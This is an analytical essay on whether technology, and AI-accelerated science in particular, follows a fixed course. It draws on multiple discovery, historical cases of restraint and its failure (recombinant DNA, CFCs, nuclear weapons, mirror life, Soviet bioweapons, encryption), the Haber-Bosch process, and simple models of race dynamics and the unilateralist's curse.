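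Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 discoveries that several people had made independently, but they didn't count the rest, so their list can't show how common multiple discovery is. It would be very strong evidence for inevitability if there were 200 discoveries in total, but if there were 20,000, multiple discovery would be rare.

A better method is to start with a complete set of new ideas and count how many have more than one source. Matt Clancy reviews attempts to do this in *How common is independent discovery?* In one, Painter and colleagues examined about 3,500 keywords new to scientific papers and found that 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the rate of independent discovery is more like 2% to 3%.

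A keyword is a crude stand-in for a discovery, and the rate is probably higher for important inventions, which more people are trying to make. But counting those takes a lot of judgement. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter had to decide whether Gray had seriously tried to develop a telephone or had only described one. Vasily Petrov discovered the electric arc before Humphry Davy but apparently never tried to make a lamp from it. Potter also had to judge whether inventors were independent, because ten people who copy one pioneer may all depend on that pioneer. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a related dispute about whether two people have made the same discovery if they reached it in different ways.

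A simple model shows what Clancy's estimate would imply. Suppose researchers reach a particular discovery independently and at random, an average of μ times a year. Of the discoveries that somebody makes in a given year, the share that two or more people make is

(1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ))

When μ is small, this is about μ/2. A share of 2.5% means μ is about 0.05, or one discovery every 20 years. If the first discoverer had never been born, the discovery would have come 20 years later on average. The real delay is probably shorter, because researchers often abandon a project when they hear that someone has beaten them, and those projects are not counted.

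In a few cases, a discoverer's work had almost no influence, so we can test directly whether others would make the same discovery. Henry Cavendish measured how electrical force weakens with distance in the early 1770s but didn't publish the result, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. Cavendish also found what is now called Ohm's law, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it. Few biologists noticed Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. Other people made all these discoveries between about 12 and 46 years later. But nobody can list the discoveries that were lost and never made again.

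AI could make multiple discovery much more common. In the same model, ten times as many independent attempts would reduce the average wait from 20 years to two and raise the share of multiple discoveries from 2.5% to about 23%. A laboratory that kept a dangerous discovery secret would then gain much less time. However, these attempts may not be very independent, because AI systems tend to produce similar ideas. And if only one company has the best system, that company's choice of problems may matter more than any single laboratory's does today.

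### Did isolated societies develop the same technology?

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues are struck by how much the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common. Both had irrigation, cities with streets in a grid, money, cotton clothing, the number zero, professional soldiers, and officials who collected taxes for a king.

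Many of these similarities are very general. Any large state has to raise revenue and organise soldiers, so the fact that Mexico and Spain both did is weak evidence about whether each would have invented the steam engine. More specific comparisons show more differences. The Spanish had iron tools, guns and ships that could cross an ocean, and the Aztecs had none of these.

There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Europeans learned about zero from India, through Arab mathematicians. The societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa had been exchanging inventions for thousands of years, so comparing them with the Americas is closer to a single comparison than to dozens.

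Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* concentrates on the wheel. The peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but didn't build carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than 60 miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals.

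A determinist can plausibly answer that carts are much less useful without horses or oxen, especially in mountains. But Europeans had both wheels and animals and still took more than 4,000 years to adopt the wheelbarrow widely. So simple, useful inventions can appear long after they become possible. Societies can also solve the same problem differently. The Incas governed millions of people without writing in the usual sense, and kept records on knotted cords.

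Determinists can also point out that Mexico has carts and cars now. Drago considers this reply unfalsifiable, because any missing technology might still arrive one day. He adds that the wheeled cart spread to Mexico from elsewhere, so its presence there doesn't show that Mexicans would have invented it. He is right about invention, but the spread of technology still helps the determinists, because in a connected world only one laboratory has to discover something before everybody can have it.

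### Does competition force everyone to adopt?

Dafoe explains how technology might follow a fixed course even if nobody wants the result. He calls this explanation military-economic adaptationism, and the process it describes works much like natural selection. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, some of which make a society richer or better at fighting. Societies that adopt these expand, conquer their neighbours or frighten other societies into copying them. Those that don't adopt them become weaker and may disappear. Eventually the survivors resemble one another, even if most of their people would have preferred to live differently.

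Japan is a good example. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. After 1868 a new government built railways, factories and a conscript army on Western lines. China had faced similar threats since the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, but equally fundamental changes took about three decades longer there. Japan defeated China in the war of 1894 to 1895. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) uses the contrast to argue that states under threat are not equally able to modernise. China suffered for its delay, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but competition didn't make it modernise in time.

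The pressure could become much stronger if AI makes economies grow faster. If two equal economies grow at 1% and 3% a year, the faster one is about 2.7 times as large after 50 years. If they grow at 3% and the 20% of Amodei's dream scenario, the faster one is 4.6 times as large after only ten years, so a country might have less than a decade to change its mind.

However, falling behind isn't always fatal. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Keller points out that not all water has reached the bottom of the sea. Some has been frozen for a million years. Likewise, the Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. As a determinist would point out, the Amish survive because a powerful industrial country protects them, but this also means that competition can be weak where something shields people from it.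 Very few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, so most can now be inefficient for a long time.

Competitive pressure also depends on the type of discovery. A country that does no AI-accelerated cancer research can buy the resulting drugs, and anyone could read a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a country whose rival learned how to disable its missiles could be in serious danger. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect military research to continue wherever governments can afford it, but not to expect new antibiotics, which earn their developers too little money.

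Drago makes a stronger objection to the claim that nobody can stop a technology that offers overwhelming advantages. Unless determinists define such advantages beforehand, they can call any technology that people develop decisive and dismiss any that people reject as not very important. Barnett and colleagues do make one prediction, that AI will replace human labour entirely, but they don't give a date, so it could never be proved wrong.

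### One best design?

Barnett and colleagues think there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare technology to the eyes of people and octopuses, which evolved separately but both have a lens, an iris and a retina. Their theory is harder to reconcile with the work of the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, whom Heilbroner quotes. Gilfillan counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner saw these clusters as evidence that inventions don't arrive at random, but they also show that a need can be predictable even when it's unclear how people will meet it.

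Social constructionists study how people choose between such solutions. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as an example. Athletic young men liked the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, because it was fast and a little dangerous. Women and older riders considered it unsafe. John Boyd Dunlop's air-filled tyre was meant to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders started winning races on it. In Pinch and Bijker's view, no design was simply the best, because people first had to agree on what a bicycle was for. Philip Brey's guide to this school, *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, stresses that innovation doesn't follow a straight line from theory to finished product.

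Determinists reply that the argument over bicycle design lasted only a couple of decades. By the 1890s most manufacturers were making bicycles with two wheels of similar size and a chain, and most still do. Social groups influenced how the design developed, but mechanics and human anatomy may have determined the result. This reply is convincing for bicycles, because almost all riders want to move forward and stay upright, but less convincing where people want different things, such as cities designed for cars or for trains.

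Research AI could still take several forms. Drago would like companies to develop AI that makes people more productive, and thinks it could stay competitive because it has more potential customers and so more chances to improve. Both sides have a financial interest in their predictions, since his company builds this kind of AI and Mechanize profits from automation. In mathematics, both approaches produced major results in autumn 2026, with OpenAI using single prompts and Alpöge working with Claude for months. Since expert guidance is slow and expensive, competition will probably favour autonomous systems wherever a computer can check the answer. There is less reason to expect this soon in medicine, where people still have to run experiments and take responsibility for patients.

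### Dates and sequences

The order of inventions is fixed only where one depends on another. If each of ten technologies requires the one before it, they can arrive in only one order. If they form two separate chains of five, there are 252 possible orders. If none depends on another, there are more than 3.6 million. Heilbroner is right that nuclear power could not come before electricity, but this doesn't show whether a vaccine will come before a new biological weapon. Drago points out that building better defences doesn't require building better weapons first.

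Social conditions can also determine where an invention succeeds. Heilbroner himself gives the example of interchangeable parts, which workshops in France and then England tried first. Neither government took enough interest, and there was too little demand. The system succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and skilled labour was expensive.

Dates are even harder to predict. Forecasters in 2022 knew that AI might win a gold medal in mathematics but gave it little chance of doing so by 2025, and they expected cheap hydrogen too soon. They could identify likely technologies much more easily than they could predict when those technologies would arrive. This fits Heilbroner's version of predictability but offers little help to anyone planning for a particular decade.

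Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. This suggests that a technology arrives soon after it becomes possible. But the necessary chips descended from graphics cards that companies had developed largely for video games. Drago adds that Google chose to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that donors paid for OpenAI's early work without expecting a profit. He thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. That is a guess, because nobody knows how soon others would have made the same choices, but they probably brought it at least somewhat closer.

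Mechanize's founders presumably also think people have some influence over the course of technology. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and they end their essay by advertising for engineers. Drago compares them to Marx, who called revolution inevitable and then wrote a pamphlet to help start one. The comparison doesn't refute them, since somebody still has to build an inevitable technology. But it shows that even committed determinists believe people can change when a technology arrives. This is a large concession for AI-accelerated science, because the forecasts there are mainly about speed.

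### The same technology in different societies

Determinists are right that technology can have deep social effects. Keller, who also calls himself a technodeterminist, mentions research on rice and wheat. Rice farmers often need shared irrigation, which encourages cooperation beyond the family, while families can grow wheat more independently. Keller also argues that ploughs made societies more patriarchal than hoes did, because ploughing rewarded physical strength.

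These are tendencies, and politics can easily outweigh them. In 1945 the two halves of Korea shared a language, a culture and a similar level of technology. Today average income is more than twenty times as high in the South as in the North. Competition may be punishing North Korea, but its government has survived for about 80 years. Movable type also had different effects in different places. Printers in China were using it about 400 years before Johannes Gutenberg, but it transformed publishing much faster in Europe, partly because European alphabets need far fewer pieces of type than Chinese writing does.

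Sometimes the outcome may depend on one person. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Almost everything people cared about would still have depended on whether there was a nuclear war, even if the survivors would eventually have rebuilt the same technologies, as a determinist could argue.

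Keller makes the same point about less extreme cases. Britain was probably going to lose its empire whatever anybody did. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. If AI eventually does most scientific work, how that happens could matter just as much. Keller worries especially about governments that no longer need their citizens' labour and so have less reason to treat them well. Barnett and colleagues predict great abundance and new cures but say very little about who would receive them.

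Belief in determinism can itself affect the course of technology. A company that expects its rivals to build something anyway has less reason to hold back. If every company thinks this way, they will all build it, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary complains that almost every influential American who talks about AI, including Senator Bernie Sanders, treats it as an outside force that people have to adapt to. Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and considers this belief bad for democracy.

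Academic critics haven't offered the public much of an alternative. Zachary quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that constructionist ideas are useful for understanding past choices but "distinctly impotent" for present ones. We can easily see in hindsight that cyclists could have chosen differently, but it is much harder to say who could change the course of AI now, and how.

Heilbroner thought technology seemed to run by itself because markets and science were producing rapid change while societies had barely begun to develop ways of controlling it. He therefore saw determinism as a problem of a particular period in history, and expected it to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

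## When have people refused or redirected a technology?

People have sometimes turned down a powerful technology, and determinists need to explain why. Barnett and colleagues think governments can delay or regulate one but can't prevent it, unless it has good substitutes or its benefits are decades away. History supports part of this rule, but people often have to create the substitutes, and restraint also depends on whether anyone can detect cheating.

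### Restraint that held, at least partly

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might infect people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The American government issued safety rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harm didn't appear.

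Asilomar is probably the most famous example of scientists restraining themselves, but they gave up only about seven months of work. The pause was also fairly easy to organise, because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them relied on public grants. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that scientists would give up something valuable for good.

The restraint on cloning people has lasted much longer. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has proved that they cloned a baby. The danger to the child is probably a major reason, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Most people also find the idea repellent, and infertile couples have other options. The long wait for any advantage may also have held countries back, but it probably matters less than the danger,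 because a clinic could have charged parents immediately. Companies already clone pet dogs for about $50,000. Even a strong norm can fail to stop a determined individual. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, which most of his profession considered unacceptable.

Far more money was at stake with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to halve CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later agreed to end it. The world has since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

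Refrigerators now work without CFCs, but many of the substitutes weren't ready when governments signed the treaty, so this case fits the substitutes rule less well than it may appear to. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The threat of a ban helped create the substitutes that made the ban affordable. Cheating was also easy to detect, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

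Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody prevented them and they are Barnett and colleagues' main example of a technology that people couldn't stop. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, which is probably much safer than 25. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Making the material for a bomb requires large facilities that are hard to hide, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most countries to accept inspections. The United States also promised to defend many countries, which gave them a partial substitute for their own weapons. The system has had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

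### Mirror life

The newest case is the mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed, so immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not work against it.

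Biologists were once enthusiastic about mirror life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms could run industrial processes without catching infections or affecting other life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who wanted to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

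In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) that nobody should create mirror life unless new evidence dispelled their concerns. Several of them had previously worked towards creating it, which made their warning more persuasive.

The response has been quick but incomplete. No research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism now. Several American funders have refused to support such work, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose access to federal life-science funds for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and it says that such a ban would require a new law. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a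 Chinese report on the policy, said in September that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. *Mirror Life*, a sceptical blog post, argues that earlier calls for bans also predicted disasters that never came. Asilomar supports this argument, although the precautions may be one reason no disaster happened.

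People have given up very little so far by refusing to create mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to have few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. Individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without creating an organism.

Deciding where to stop will be harder. Every cell needs ribosomes, the structures that make its proteins, so a mirror ribosome would be a large step towards a mirror cell. It might also make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the 2024 warning and runs a company that studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". At a 2026 workshop of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, one speaker suggested that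 the ribosome might be a red line, while another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. If scientists did give up the mirror ribosome, the case would be a better test of restraint, because they would be giving up something useful.

### Restraint that failed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

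The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members no right to routine inspections. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty now covers 189 countries and still has no independent inspection body. Some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too, and they had no reliable way to check. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it built biological weapons anyway.

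British bans on exporting machinery failed for a different reason: customs officers could search a ship, but they couldn't detect designs that a passenger had memorized. From the 18th century, Parliament prohibited the export of textile machines and the emigration of the workers who understood them. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States, where he was soon building machines in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last restrictions on machinery in 1843.

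American export controls on encryption were even harder to enforce. In the early 1990s, the government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters printed the source code as a book, because the export rules didn't apply to books, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

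Barnett and colleagues cite both the machinery and the encryption controls as evidence for their rule. Both cases fit it well, because each technology offered a large, immediate advantage and had no equally good substitute. But thousands of people could also break each ban without being noticed, so these cases can't show whether the lack of substitutes was the main reason the bans failed.

### Who would have benefited?

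AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, draws lessons from three of them.

Nuclear power is one example, and countries had substitutes for it in coal and gas. AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. A limit on using a technology can therefore slow its development for decades.

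Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works, fit the rule less well. AI Impacts thinks they might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ordinary trials were a slower substitute, and the pandemic was killing thousands of people a day. Ethics committees had a strong reason to be cautious, because people blame them if a volunteer dies but give them little credit for an earlier vaccine.

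Geoengineering is a similar case. AI Impacts roughly estimates that cooling the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, and nothing else would work as quickly. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. This restraint may be weakening. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of scientific papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Private investors are now paying to develop the particles that would be used for cooling.

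AI Impacts doubts whether anyone in its own cases was strongly tempted to go ahead. Restraint is much easier when the organisation holding back gives up little. Most of the benefit from earlier vaccines or a cooler planet would have gone to the public, and a drug company that finished its trial a month early would have sold few extra doses.

### How solar power became a substitute

Governments can also redirect a technology by paying for an alternative. Drago considers renewable energy one of the best examples of differential technological development, the deliberate speeding up of protective technologies and slowing down of dangerous ones. In today's money, solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and well under $1 now.

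The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many panels, therefore cut the price to about a ninth (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). For production to grow that much, somebody had to buy panels while they were still expensive. Satellite operators bought some of the earliest. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production to supply the market.

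Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually, as a determinist could point out, but without the subsidies it might have happened decades later, with much more carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power also shows a weakness in the substitutes rule. In 1990 a believer in the rule would have said that nobody could give up fossil fuels because nothing else was as cheap. That was true then, but it became much less true because governments chose to subsidize solar power.

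### How well does the rule hold?

None of these cases clearly breaks the strictest version of the rule, since there is no proven example of the whole world refusing a technology that offered an immediate, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage. But the rule is a poor guide to who will have a technology, how much they will use it or when it will arrive. Someone relying on it would not have expected so few countries to build nuclear weapons, or the Soviet Union to risk so much for biological weapons it hardly needed.

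| Case | Advantage forgone | Visibility of violations | Capable actors | Substitutes | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small, a few months' work | Fairly high | Few laboratories | Safer experiments | Yes, until safety rules replaced the pause |
| Human cloning | Small for countries, larger for clinics | Medium | Many laboratories | Other fertility treatments | Yes, for 30 years |
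| CFCs | Medium | High | Few large producers | Mostly arrived after the treaty | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Fairly high | Dozens of countries | Protection by allies, for some | Partly |
| Mirror life | Small so far | Probably low | None yet | Mirror molecules made without cells | Yes, for two years |
| Nuclear power | Large | High | Dozens of countries | Fossil fuels | In some countries |
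| Challenge trials | Large, but mostly for the public | High | Few companies | Slower trials | Mostly |
| Geoengineering | Large, but shared | High if large | Many governments | Cutting emissions, slowly | So far |
| Soviet biological weapons | Unclear | Low | Few governments | Nuclear weapons | No |
| British machinery | Large | Low | Many skilled workers | Poor | No |
| Strong encryption | Large | Low | Anyone with a computer | Poor | No |
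| AI-accelerated research | Very large, and owners can keep much of it | Medium for building the largest systems, low for using them | Few for the best systems, many for weaker ones | Slower research by people | Undecided |

How easily violations could be detected separates these cases better than whether substitutes were available. Violations were hard to detect in all three clear failures. They were mostly easier to detect where restraint held or partly held, apart from mirror life, which nobody can make yet. This is only a rough pattern in 11 well-known cases, and AI Impacts looks specifically for cases where people held back, so the table can't show how often restraint works.

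### What this means for AI-accelerated research

A general refusal to use AI in research looks very unlikely. A drug company or an army that used it could keep much of the advantage, unlike a company that ran a challenge trial. Human scientists could do the work instead, but more slowly. Anyone can see a nuclear power station being built, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a powerful AI may look just like one updating a search engine. A trained model is also a file that people can copy, much like the encryption software PGP.

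The comparison with these past cases is misleading in one respect, because AI-accelerated research is a way of producing many technologies. A country could use AI to look for cancer drugs but refuse to make mirror bacteria, and lose almost nothing. Restraint is therefore much more plausible for particular dangerous results than for the whole method. But rules that control laboratories may miss the stage that AI speeds up most. American policy on dangerous biology generally allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, though it applies once someone proposes to make one.

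AI could also change the conditions while people are trying to restrain a technology. Think Global Health describes it as reassuring that making mirror bacteria would still take huge resources and expertise. In 2024, scientists estimated that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away, but if the relevant biology went ten times faster, it would take one to three years. More people might also be able to make it. AI Impacts argues that the risk from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so a few violations of a restriction are tolerable, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. The same would be true of a single mirror bacterium that spread.

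Faster research would also leave less time to organise restraint. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. If technology moved ten times faster, governments would have to reach a similar agreement in about 16 months to keep pace. AI might help by finding substitutes sooner, which would make it cheaper to give up the dangerous technology. But companies spent several years testing whether the replacements for CFCs were toxic. Many of those replacements also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments did not agree to phase down until 2016.

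## How much do deployers' intentions matter?

Governments banned CFCs to protect the ozone layer. The ban also slowed global warming, largely by accident, because CFCs trap more heat than most of the gases that replaced them. Results often differ from what people intended, for better or worse. In AI-accelerated science, a deployer turns its goal into a decision, an AI system carries out the decision, and other people use what the system finds. The result can depart from the deployer's intention, good or bad, at any of these steps.

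### Food and explosives from air

Ammonia is probably the best historical example. Farmers need nitrogen for fertiliser and armies need it for explosives, but the nitrogen in air is too unreactive for either. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that he could combine it with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia. Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, scaled up Haber's method for industrial production.

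Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that fertiliser made from synthetic ammonia was feeding 48% of the world's people by 2008. They also link ammonia synthesis to 100 to 150 million deaths in 20th-century wars, because it supplies the raw material for most ammunition. Fertiliser is by far the larger use today. According to Brioche (2026), in *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia*, world ammonia output in 2025 contained about 160 million tonnes of nitrogen, and about 88% of American production went into fertiliser.

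Neither of the first two figures shows how much difference Haber made. The war figure seems to include almost everyone who died in the century's wars, and in the First World War the Allies could still make explosives from nitrate mined in Chile. The food figure is firmer. According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), it is very unlikely that manure and crops such as beans, which add nitrogen to the soil, could have fed as many people. But synthetic nitrogen did not depend on Haber alone. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier had patented a similar method in 1901 and given up when his apparatus exploded, and other companies were already capturing nitrogen by two other methods.

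In his Nobel lecture, Haber said his main aim had been to meet the growing demand for food. Erisman and colleagues say he also wanted to supply explosives. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) suggests that neither aim explains much about why he did the work. Haber began trying to make ammonia in 1904 because two Viennese industrialists asked him to, and he got only a trace. He tried high pressure after a rival, Walther Nernst, attacked his results.

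BASF ran more than 2,000 tests to find a cheap catalyst for making ammonia, and in September 1913 it opened a plant to make fertiliser. Fifteen months later, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. BASF's Carl Bosch promised to supply the army with nitrate for explosives, and the government gave the company six million marks to expand. By the end of the war, Germany was making 650 tons of synthetic ammonia a day, compared with 20 when the plant opened.

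If BASF had refused, the army would have had fewer shells, but it had other suppliers. In 1918 the chemical company Hoechst made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, which explosives require, while BASF made 140. Hoechst got much of its nitrogen from a rival process.

BASF developed the Haber-Bosch process for farmers, but the state subsidised factories that used it to supply the war. After the war, Bosch dissuaded the French from closing the factories, but had to let France use the patent, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* recounts. The factories went on to make fertiliser for farmers. Nobody planned the resulting pollution either. In 2005 farms used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the process, but only 17 million reached people in food. Much of the rest escaped into air and water.

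| Who | What they controlled | What they didn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Haber | The laboratory method | Who made ammonia, and what for |
| BASF | The design of the factories and, in peacetime, what they made | Wartime demand, and who could use the patent afterwards |
| The German state | Wartime subsidies and priorities | The blockade, and what other countries did with the process |

Haber's intentions mattered much more to the history of poison gas. He took the initiative in developing chemical weapons and persuaded the generals to test one, according to *A brief biography of Fritz Haber (1868-1934)* (Friedrich, 2016). On 22 April 1915, German troops released 167 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, killing about 1,000 people. The chemist Emil Fischer, who had helped to organise Germany's nitrogen supply, hoped the attack would fail because he expected other countries to copy it, and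 Britain did use chlorine five months later.

One way to judge how much intentions matter is to imagine someone else in the same job, under the same pressures. Almost any German chemical company would have expanded ammonia production in 1915, so BASF's goals explain little about the expansion. But Haber's goals explain a good deal about gas warfare, at least about when it began, because Fischer, who was also a patriotic and eminent chemist, didn't want it.

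### When rivals cut corners

Commercial competition can also push well-meaning people into dangerous decisions. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call for more attention to structural risk, which comes from the incentives people face. They argue that in many situations the danger would be about the same if the person at fault had behaved differently. Analysts usually divide AI's dangers into accidents and misuse, then look for that person, either a careless engineer or a criminal. After an avalanche, Zwetsloot and Dafoe say, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide.

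One example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. The pressure made a bad decision more likely but not inevitable, since other companies were testing driverless cars in the same market without killing a pedestrian.

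The same pressure could affect research AI. Suppose two companies have each built a system for designing proteins, and each can either release it now or test it for six months first. Together they will earn $60 million, which they split equally if they release at the same time. If one releases first, it gets $45 million. Each untested release has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs both companies $200 million each, so it costs each company $10 million on average. One company's expected earnings are as follows.

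| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | $30 million | $5 million |
| Company releases now | $35 million | $10 million |

A company earns $5 million more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release now and expect $10 million each, although they could have had $30 million each if both had tested. A conscientious company could test anyway, which would halve the number of untested releases. With 20 companies, one company's decision to test would reduce that number by only a twentieth. Its investors also might not tolerate the losses for long.

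Research can also create dangerous incentives where there were none. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might help a country track its rival's missile submarines. The rival would then have more reason to strike first in a crisis, before it lost its weapons. This could happen even if both governments only wanted to defend themselves and the scientists who developed the sensors were studying whales.

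### One actor in fifty

As a technology spreads, more people's intentions start to matter. Suppose that 50 organisations can use AI to redesign viruses, and that each independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%, although each organisation looks fairly safe by itself. With 200 organisations, it is 87%.

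The worst organisation can matter far more than the average one. Suppose instead that 49 of the 50 each have only a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and the other has a 35% chance. The average risk is lower than before, but the chance of at least one disaster is still 38%. Making the 49 careful organisations perfectly safe would reduce that only to 35%, while stopping the reckless one would reduce it to about 5%.

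These figures assume that the organisations fail independently. If they all use the same model with the same safeguards, they are more likely to fail together. That lowers the chance of any disaster at all, but a disaster could be much larger.

The reckless organisation may also have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several people all want to do good and each can act alone, somebody will act more often than is best for everyone, because whoever most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to go ahead. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, in which the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much. One example on the EA Forum is the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia, where they destroyed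 crops and native plants over much of the continent.

For instance, suppose five laboratories are deciding whether to publish a method for altering viruses, and that publication would do harm. Each laboratory estimates the net benefit honestly, but with random errors whose standard deviation is as large as the harm itself. Each then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. If any of them can publish alone, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. If they publish only when a majority agrees, the chance falls to 3%.

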